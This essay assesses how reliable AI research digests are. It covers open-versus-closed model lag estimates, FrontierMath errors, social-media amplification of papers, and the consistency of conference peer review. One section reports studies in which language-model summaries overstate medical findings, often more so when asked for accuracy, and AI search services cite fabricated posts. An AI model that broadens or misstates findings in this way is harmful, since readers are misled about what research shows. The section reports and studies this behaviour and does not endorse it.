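*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by one day per day since then. Readers therefore need to know whether a quoted lag is measured to the release date or to today. At release, other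 well-known models had trailed by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 95 days (Kimi K3), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of task length: the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted one trend to open models and one to closed models. If closed models handle tasks $r$ times as long as open ones, and their task length doubles every $T$ months, then the lag $L$ is

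$$L = T \log_2 r$$

Mozilla gives a ratio of 1.74 and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which together imply the published lag of about 4.4 months. It also gives a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both trends are right, the lag is shrinking, and the 4.4-month figure applies only to one point in time.

Epoch AI's estimate, which Mozilla quotes next to its own, is about four months. It comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and accounts for their difficulty. The gap averaged eight points but was five on 1 September 2026, which is about two and a half months if points convert to time at the same rate.

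| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Date when a closed model first reached the same score | 93 days for the leader; 64 to 175 days at release for the models above |
| Mozilla | Trends in the length of tasks that models complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Average gap on an index of many benchmarks | About 4 months |

The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. All of them date closed models by public release and compare largely the same models, and developers of both open and closed models tune them for the popular benchmarks. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open source, also has a stake in the answer, although it published figures that are unfavourable to open models. An average lag of four months can also hide a tie on one kind of work and a long delay on another. On a test of finding several facts in a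 text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%, but Kimi K3 took first place in a public ranking for building websites.

SemiAnalysis objects to using one set of benchmarks for all models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era": its makers design it to separate the models of the day, developers then train towards it, and eventually all models score near the top. An open model can then appear to have caught up because the benchmark no longer measures the difference. They divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, choose benchmarks for each, and find that the time open models took to match the first closed model of the era halved with each era.

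This objection weakens long comparisons, such as one between the lag of Llama 3.1 in 2024 and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro now. It matters less for two models released within a few months of each other. The alternative also has weaknesses. Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by "personal taste", and three eras give only two halvings, which is weak evidence of a trend. It also measures how quickly open models match the first model of an era, rather than how far they trail the closed leader, which may already be well ahead.

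All these methods underestimate how far open-weight models are behind the true frontier. They measure the lag from the date a company releases a closed model, but the company had that model earlier and may have a better one it has not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real lag of an open-weight release is the published figure plus the time the equivalent closed model spent inside the company, which outsiders seldom know, so four months is best treated as a minimum.

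### How verdicts on 2025 have aged

Year-end reviews are a harder test of accuracy than catalogues because the writer has to judge the significance of a year's developments before their consequences are known. Several judgements available at the end of 2025 can now be compared with what followed.

One judgement was that AI had contributed only new consequences of known facts and techniques to research mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI systems had resolved several open problems by August 2026. They selected 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean, a program that checks proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. If the judgement meant that AI could not yet settle questions that had defeated people, it was out of date in well under a year.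 It may still be true if it meant that every AI proof builds on existing methods, but most human proofs do too.

Another judgement was that companies had turned away from larger pretraining runs because reinforcement learning gave more improvement for the money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, from February 2025. That fits the judgement, but the group stresses its "extremely wide uncertainty", and the estimate doesn't show why companies didn't do larger runs.

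Many people also found the models of 2025 far more impressive than those of 2024 but not proportionally more useful, though programmers disputed this at the time. The following year brought a sharp change, at least at one company. Benaich cites an internal Anthropic index on which Claude led 26% of the measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The index is Anthropic's own and concerns 2026, so it cannot settle whether the judgment about 2025 was right, but it does show that a judgment about usefulness in one year is a poor guide to the next.

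A fourth judgement concerned small recursive transformers, which reuse the same layers several times. Raschka had featured them among the alternatives to standard models, but sceptics objected that they worked only on one narrow kind of problem. Developers have since used a related idea in general language models. Nanbeige 4.2 runs its 22 layers twice, and a model NVIDIA released in October 2026 repeats a core of 20 layers. Both have about four billion parameters, so sceptics could reply that the idea has not yet been shown to work at the size of frontier models.

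Of these judgements, those about AI's limits went out of date fastest. Live Science accurately reported that the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics questions, when Epoch AI introduced it in late 2024. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was solving 88% of the hardest tier, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

### How soon annual reports go out of date

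Annual publication makes the problem worse. Stanford University's AI Index usually appears in April and mainly covers the previous calendar year, so its oldest figures are about fifteen months old at publication. The State of AI Report appears in October with more recent material, but Benaich wrote in the 2026 edition that models were nearing the maximum scores within months on benchmarks intended to challenge them for years, including those featured a year earlier. Publication dates also affect how the report grades forecasts. The team gave half credit to a forecast that opposition to data centres would sway the American elections of November 2026, because the report went to press a month before the vote.

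Even an updated report can fall behind. In the September edition of Mozilla's report, its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that in the six weeks since the first draft, a major American laboratory had returned to open weights and Washington had debated and rejected a ban on them. Many of the comparisons in that edition use Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, the stronger Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, the day Mozilla took its snapshot of the rankings.

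Some statements in a digest stay true longer than others. A statement about which model leads may stay true for a few weeks, and one about what models cannot do for perhaps a few months. A correct description of Kimi K3's layers will still be correct in ten years, because a published set of weights doesn't change.

### When the source itself is wrong

FrontierMath also shows how an accurate digest can mislead. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed its problems, which are original and mostly unpublished, so digest writers had good reason to trust the scores. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction, similar to the error rate of other major benchmarks. Epoch AI later reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and it allowed for 10%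 to be cautious.

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the collection. On 12 June Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 and removed 12 of the original 350:

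| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch AI's finding that scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Digests that relied on the earlier scores were therefore mostly right about which model was ahead, but they understated how much mathematics the models could do. The usual worry about benchmarks is the opposite, that companies inflate their scores by training on the test material. The errors also undermine Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Epoch AI had subtracted 10% to allow for faulty problems, but the audit found more than four times as many, so some of the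 problems that looked too hard were probably faulty.

The corrections account for only part of the progress since late 2025, when the best models still failed on most of Tier 4. The audit changed only 12 of the 43 problems that remain in the tier, so most of the problems Fable 5 solved to score 88% must have been sound all along. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's newsletter, describes the corrected results as a significant increase in mathematical ability.

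No digest writer could have found these errors, because Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to a subset. A writer could have mentioned that arrangement and reported the published error estimate with the score, but the estimate was too low by a factor of eight.

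## What happens to a result as it is shared and summarised?

A digest can describe a result only if someone notices it among the thousands of AI papers that appear each year. The people who pass results on choose which ones to share and may change their meaning when describing them. Researchers have measured both the selection and the changes in meaning, although much of the evidence comes from medicine and biology.

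### Do popular accounts pick better papers?

*Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studies two large accounts on X, those of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, which regularly post other people's new preprints. The researchers collected more than 8,000 papers that the accounts shared between 2018 and 2023, and paired most of them with similar papers that the accounts had not shared. The accounts posted half of the papers they shared within a day of their reaching arXiv, often before any conference had accepted them.

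They matched each paper with one that had the same publication year, venue and open-access status. The two also had to fall in the same bands for number of authors and for four measures of the authors' prominence, based on earlier citations. Among the papers that met these criteria, an algorithm picked the one with the most similar title and abstract.

Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The medians for shared papers were 1.7 and 2.6 times as high, which the researchers round up to "2-3 times" in their abstract.

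Weissburg and colleagues checked whether the accounts had simply picked better papers by comparing conference review scores, which they could find for 939 of 7,222 pairs. They detected no difference, but both papers in a pair came from the same venue, so they had usually passed the same reviewing standard. The accounts don't seem to pick the papers that reviewers preferred among similar ones from the same venue, though they may well pick better papers than the arXiv average.

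To argue that sharing itself raised citations, the researchers used a method called negative-outcome control. It requires a second measure that hidden differences between papers, such as quality, would affect but sharing would not. Any gap on that measure must then come from the hidden differences, so researchers can subtract it. Weissburg and colleagues chose review scores. Let $\bar{Y}$ be the share of papers that are highly cited and $\bar{N}$ the share with high review scores. The estimated effect of sharing is

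$$\left(\bar{Y}_{\text{shared}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{unshared}}\right) - \left(\bar{N}_{\text{shared}} - \bar{N}_{\text{unshared}}\right)$$

Suppose that 60% of shared papers and 41% of the others are highly cited, a gap of 19 percentage points. If shared papers are also 4 points more likely to have high review scores, subtracting that difference leaves an estimate of 15 points. In the real data, the gap before subtraction was 19 points when "highly cited" meant the top half of papers and 9 points when it meant the top tenth. The subtraction reduced the estimates, but their 95% confidence intervals all stayed above zero.

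The method depends on two main assumptions: that sharing doesn't affect review scores, and that the hidden differences affect citations and review scores equally. Reviewers may have seen the posts, which would violate the first assumption. The second is more doubtful, because an exciting demonstration or a famous company's name could attract both posts and citations without impressing reviewers. The correction would then subtract too little, and the accounts would get credit for citations the papers would have received anyway. Weissburg and colleagues list hype among the hidden factors, and they couldn't match papers by institution because the affiliation data were too poor. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure of the cause without a randomised trial.

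### Trials of tweeting

In a randomised trial, chance decides which papers someone promotes, so hidden differences between promoted and unpromoted papers tend to even out. Several research groups have run such trials in other fields. Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues (2020), in *If I tweet will you cite later?*, followed up a public-health trial they first reported in 2016. Branch, Cȏté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, promoted papers from their own Twitter accounts, which averaged about 15,000 followers. Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025), in *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, tested a single post from a neurosurgery journal.

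| Trial | Papers promoted | Papers not promoted | Mean citations, promoted | Mean citations, not promoted | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonia and colleagues | 65 | 65 | 4.1 | 3.7 | At least 2 years |
| Branch and colleagues | 110 | 440 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3 years |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 89 | 88 | 12.8 | 16.5 | 4.5 years |

None of these differences is statistically significant. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial of 162 articles, also found no significant gain in citations after a year, although promoted articles scored higher on a measure of online attention.

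In the five journals for which Branch and colleagues had download figures, readers downloaded tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. Citations rose by 12% on Google Scholar and 7% on another database, but the trial was too small to distinguish these increases from chance. The researchers calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to confirm the larger increase and 770 to confirm the smaller.

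Some trials have reported that promoting papers increases their citations. In one, described by Branch and colleagues, Luc and colleagues promoted papers from 13 accounts. They reported that these papers gained 3.1 citations after a year, compared with 0.7 for the other papers. An outside reanalysis found no benefit, but Luc and colleagues stood by their result. In another trial, Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues found 12% more citations for promoted papers, but they had also made those papers free to read for a day.

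Studies without random assignment easily find a link between tweets and citations. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* reports that, among 1,599 papers, those with more tweets also had more citations. Branch and colleagues think the most likely explanation for such findings is that important papers attract both.

The trials don't refute Weissburg and colleagues' conclusion about AI. The tweets in Branch and colleagues' trial brought an average of only 18 clicks each, and AI researchers rely on X far more than most scientists do, so a post from a large AI account could plausibly affect citations. However, the trials are a good reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller than the difference in medians.

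### When AI systems choose what to read

Some digests now use language models for part of their selection. Backlist, for example, uses one to score posts. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether language models follow others' choices when deciding what to read. Each of 1,000 AI agents, all fresh runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, received the titles and abstracts of the 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and chose which ones it would read in full.

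Chupilkin divided the agents into ten groups of 100. In five groups, the agents chose papers independently. In the other five, they chose in turn and could see how many earlier agents in their group had picked each paper.

| | Independent groups | Groups that saw earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once in an average group | 74.8 | 53.4 |
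| Papers chosen at least once across all five groups | 90 | 73 |
| Papers that received 80% of a group's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The agents in both conditions ranked the papers in nearly the same order, so seeing earlier choices mostly concentrated attention on papers they already favoured. A second experiment tested whether popularity alone could change their choices. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal, gave a random half of them five invented selections each, and had ten new agents choose in turn. Across 20 such groups, each paper had this head start in half. Agents picked a paper 60% of the time when it had the head start and 14% of the time when it didn't.

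Part of that difference may come from papers with a head start taking attention away from the others, so five fake selections might add less than 46 points to a paper's chances in an otherwise normal list. The agents also had no way of knowing that the selections were fake, and following other readers can be reasonable. The experiment used one model and papers from one economics journal, but it suggests that a digest whose model is given likes or citation counts could turn chance early popularity into lasting attention.

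AI search tools can also give prominence to unchecked claims. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*) published posts about a concept they had made up, and within seven days 8 of the 10 services they tested had cited the posts.

Popularity is therefore good evidence that people or machines have noticed a result, but poor evidence that it is true. Someone can like, share or cite a paper without repeating any of its experiments, and researchers also cite papers to criticise them. Attention can help indirectly, because more people may try to test a well-known result, but the evidence then comes from their tests. For example, Wang and colleagues' comparison of 72 models is better evidence about Gated DeltaNet than any number of posts about it.

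### From the paper to the news

Exaggeration can begin in the paper itself. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an open-weight OpenAI model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, where authors usually weigh their findings. A language model's ratings are only a rough measure, but these suggest that a digest writer who reads only abstracts will often see the strongest version of a claim.

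Press releases can add to the problem. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice than the paper gave, stronger claims of cause and effect based on correlations, and stronger claims about people based on research in animals or cells. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with 348 later releases.

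| Kind of exaggeration | Releases from | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

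For claims about cause and effect and claims about people, the pattern held both times. Most news stories exaggerated when the press release did, and few exaggerated when it didn't. For advice, the pattern disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was poor. If a study linked chocolate to better health and a press officer sensibly added a warning not to eat too much, they had to count the warning as exaggeration.

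These studies don't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate the same findings. But journalists often work from press releases, so that explanation is reasonable. Both studies also measured accuracy against the original paper, so they missed any exaggeration already in it.

Exaggeration seemed to do little to help press releases get news coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to coverage, compared with 50% of the others. In the later sample, the figures were 57% and 56%. However, Bratton and colleagues note that Schat and colleagues had found exaggerated releases from Dutch universities 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

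In AI, a company's launch announcement serves much the same purpose as a university press release, but there is often no paper to compare it with. Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3-Next, for example, did not include the experiments behind its claim about attention layers, so a digest writer could not check whether the claim went beyond the results.

### Summaries by language models

Language models can also broaden a claim when they summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one trial found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide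 controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

The researchers gave several models the same 100 medical abstracts, once with a plain request for a summary and once with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. The table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion:

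| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some models with specialists who summarise medical articles for other doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the specialists.

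Odds are easy to misread. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they grow much faster than the chance itself when an outcome is common. The paper describes Llama 3.3's tendency to generalise as 39 times that of the original abstracts, but this figure is a ratio of odds. The percentages, 89% and 20%, differ by a factor of only about four and a half. A digest that copied the larger number without explaining it would exaggerate the finding.

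A broad conclusion is also not necessarily false. Peters and Chin-Yee counted "does not significantly increase" as broader than "did not result in significantly more", though many editors would consider this change of tense harmless. Their percentages measure how often models broadened a claim, and only some of those cases would mislead a reader.

All ten models are now old, and tests of newer ones have given mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers to questions about cancer research papers. Two smaller models made 2 and 7. This is encouraging, but a model with a true error rate of about 4% could still make no errors in 75 answers. The larger models also left out more than the smaller ones, and an omission can make a summary too broad even if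 it contains no false statement. This may be easier to avoid when answering a specific question than when summarising, because the question identifies which detail matters.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material that included science news and academic talks. Paid raters, who did not know which summaries were human, ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher than humans for coherence, so readers could easily mistake a smooth summary for an accurate one.

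Liu and colleagues didn't measure overgeneralisation separately, so their results don't show whether newer models broaden claims less often than the ones Peters and Chin-Yee tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. For now, a reader of an automated digest should check a result's conditions in the paper before relying on it.

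## What does acceptance at an AI conference show?

The papers behind research digests have often been accepted at a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Acceptance usually means that a few researchers have read the authors' description of their work and a committee has decided that it deserves a place at the conference. It does not usually mean that experts have confirmed the result.

### How conferences review papers

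Computer science conferences review full papers, as journals do in other fields, and researchers often value a paper at a leading conference at least as highly as a journal article. ICML received 24,661 submissions for its 2026 meeting, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and accepted 26.6% of them, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Many of the 17,886 reviewers had to take part because they had submitted papers. In the main track, each paper received nearly four reviews on average, and each reviewer wrote about five.

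Reviewers read and score the paper, usually without knowing who wrote it. The authors reply to the criticisms, and the reviewers then discuss the paper with an area chair, who writes a summary and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare borderline papers, and the programme chairs settle the final list. One area chair, leimao (2026), describes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* being given 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and having to fit them around a job and into weekends.

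Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, even when a paper comes with code. They would have to install the software, obtain the data and sometimes rent expensive hardware for each of the five or so papers they review. ICML expects reviewers to read the body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, where authors often put their training settings and extra tests. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the NeurIPS 2021 review form, which let reviewers call themselves "fairly confident" while stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

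Reviewers can also miss flaws that are visible in the paper itself. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only 1 of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted.

### The same paper before two committees

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS tested how far its decisions depended on who reviewed a paper. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees, which worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

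| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 37%. Most of the papers they agreed on were rejected. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

A likelihood ratio expresses this more usefully. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if a statement is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that committee 1 accepted a paper, and the statement is that committee 2 accepted it too:

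$$\frac{P(\text{1 accepts} \mid \text{2 accepts})}{P(\text{1 accepts} \mid \text{2 rejects})} = \frac{22/44}{21/122} \approx 2.9$$

Committee 1 accepted half of the papers that committee 2 accepted and about 17% of those that committee 2 rejected. Papers accepted by committee 2 were therefore about three times as likely to be accepted by committee 1 as papers committee 2 rejected. Swapping the committees gives nearly the same ratio. The sample is small, and a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the ratio at roughly 1.8 to 4.7.

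This ratio measures agreement between committees, not whether a paper's claims are true. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. Reviewers also judge originality and importance, so they may reject a correct paper because they find it dull.

Acceptance could be stronger or weaker evidence that a paper is sound than the ratio of 2.9 suggests. If each committee tries to accept sound papers but makes its own independent mistakes, committee 1's acceptance is better evidence of soundness than of committee 2's approval, because committee 2 is sometimes wrong. If the committees make the same mistakes, acceptance can be weaker evidence of soundness than of the other committee's approval. For example, neither committee can easily detect from the text that the authors spent less effort tuning the baseline than their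 own method, so acceptance may be almost no evidence that the comparison was fair, however well the committees agree.

Beygelzimer and colleagues, the 2021 programme chairs, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Each paper's authors knew that two committees were reviewing it, but the committees did not. Both committees accepted 99 papers, exactly one accepted 203, and neither accepted the remaining 580. The disagreement rate was 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Again, about half of the accepted list would have changed with different reviewers.

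These counts give a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Leaving those out lowers the ratio to about 2.7, but authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews, so the fairest figure is probably between the two. The larger sample therefore supports the estimate from 2014.

The conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments without its decisions becoming noticeably less consistent, which suggests that growth alone does not make reviewing less consistent. But both experiments predate ICML's latest growth and reviewers' access to modern language models.

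The committees agreed less about which papers to highlight. One recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral presentation or a spotlight and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Six papers received a recommendation for an oral from one of the committees, and in each case the other committee accepted the paper only as an ordinary poster. A digest that covers only a conference's orals therefore relies on a more arbitrary selection than one that covers all accepted papers.

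### Why the committees disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from reviewers' tastes. Cortes and Lawrence divided each score from 2014 into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the quality on which reviewers agree, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variance of $f_i$ was 1.28 and the variance of $\epsilon_{ij}$ was 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' personal opinions, after correction for harsh and generous reviewers.

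Simulated committees with three such reviewers per paper agreed on a little over 60% of acceptances. The real committees agreed on about 50%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding reviewers made the simulated decisions more consistent, but each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

Noise in review scores also affects other research that uses them to measure quality. In their study of AK's and Komatsuzaki's posts on X, for instance, Weissburg and colleagues found no difference in scores between shared and unshared papers, but they could have missed a modest difference in quality because the scores are so noisy.

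Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs about the 203 papers on which the two committees had disagreed in 2021, and received comments on 99. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper a borderline case that could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The 7% is probably too low, because few people like to admit a mistake and those who answered may have been unusually diligent.

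Some splits were more serious, because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference normally accepted a paper if either committee did, but it rejected four that one committee had accepted because the other had found what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. With only one committee, as in an ordinary year, papers like these could have appeared in the programme. These cases show that reviewers can catch serious errors but do not do so reliably.

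Some of the inconsistency may be unavoidable. A parallel survey found that two co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed roughly a third of the time. Authors also gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, nearly three times the actual rate.

### Do higher scores predict more influence?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. They calculated the correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and several of the reviewers' scores. They used the logarithm so that a few famous papers would not dominate. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

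| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Overall quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |
| Potential impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score was practically useless for predicting citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement predicted them better, perhaps because both reviewers and later readers find a clearly written paper easier to use.

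Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The second claim is better supported than the first. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores all lie near the top of the scale. Citations also mainly measure attention, so scores that fail to predict them could still be related to correctness.

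Of the 1,264 rejected papers, 427 later appeared at other conferences or in journals, including 72 at AAAI, 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS. Another 177 were available only on arXiv. Resubmitting makes sense when decisions are noisy. In the 2021 experiment, a randomly chosen rejected paper had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other committee. Because rejected papers are often resubmitted, a reader who sees "accepted at ICML" usually cannot tell how many times the paper had been submitted before.

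### Attempts to reproduce accepted papers

Repeating a paper's experiments is a more direct check than having a second committee review it. In 2026 SAI, which the computer scientist Chenhao Tan co-founded, used AI to try to reproduce all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation. It completed 105 reproductions, and only eight of them recovered more than 80% of the paper's claims. The median share recovered was between 28% and 30%, or between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments that its system had not run.

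That rise suggests that roughly a third of the claims in a typical paper went untested, which should not be counted against the authors. The remaining failures could come from false claims or from a system running an experiment badly, by misreading the method, choosing the wrong settings or using a smaller model or dataset than the authors did. The medians show that current software, working from what authors release, can confirm only a minority of the claims in ICML's oral papers. They do not show that most of those claims are wrong, because they do not separate false claims from the system's mistakes.

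SAI's result also suits its co-founder's position. *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open* (Tan, 2026), which appeared before the conference, argues that the present system of peer review is unsustainable and that researchers should embrace AI tools for it. This doesn't justify dismissing the numbers, but it is a reason to want a separate check.

A much larger one took place in the summer of 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face held an event at which volunteers used coding agents to test papers from the same conference. According to a summary of Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge then assessed the claims:

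| Result | Papers | Share of papers examined |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Separate teams reached conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

The categories overlap, because the judge could verify one claim in a paper and reject another. The 242 conflicts are the most informative about the method, because when two teams test the same claim and get opposite answers, at least one has probably made a mistake or tested something different. Many papers had only one team, so the true rate of such errors must be higher than the 11% detected.

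The resources on offer were also modest. The organisers offered the first 750 applicants $20 each in computing credit, according to their guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026). That is far too little to train a sizeable language model. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena chose a paper about a method for processing long texts, then asked a small commercial Claude model to solve ten mathematics problems, twice each. The model got 30% right, which has no bearing on whether the paper's method works. JIghomena labelled this a proxy and claimed no verified results, but someone carelessly summarising thousands of such logs could easily count it as a failed reproduction.

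Replicating papers is difficult even for skilled people. In PaperBench, a 2025 test by OpenAI, AI agents tried to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the authors' code. The best agent scored 21% and human PhDs scored 41.4%, according to a participant in the forum discussion *On the role reproducibility for peer reviews*. The scores measure the share of thousands of small steps that the replicators completed, so 41.4% doesn't mean that the rest of the papers' claims were false. The results do provide context for SAI's medians, which would look very poor to anyone who expected a sound paper to score 100%.

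A successful reproduction is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one, at least when an AI agent did the work. If an independent run of the code produces the published numbers, the authors probably reported their experiment correctly. But the run may not show that their method is better, because it would reproduce an unfair comparison too. Testing whether the method is better requires new experiments with a well-tuned baseline.

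### Language models as reviewers

Language models now do some of the reviewing, whether or not conferences want them to. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, analyzed reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as fully machine-written and 43% as entirely human. Such detectors make mistakes and often flag human reviews that a model has only polished, but it is hard to doubt that AI use is widespread.

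ICML 2026 responded with two policies. The strict one banned reviewers from using language models. The permissive one let them use a model to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to evaluate the work. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the strict policy.

| | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
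| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
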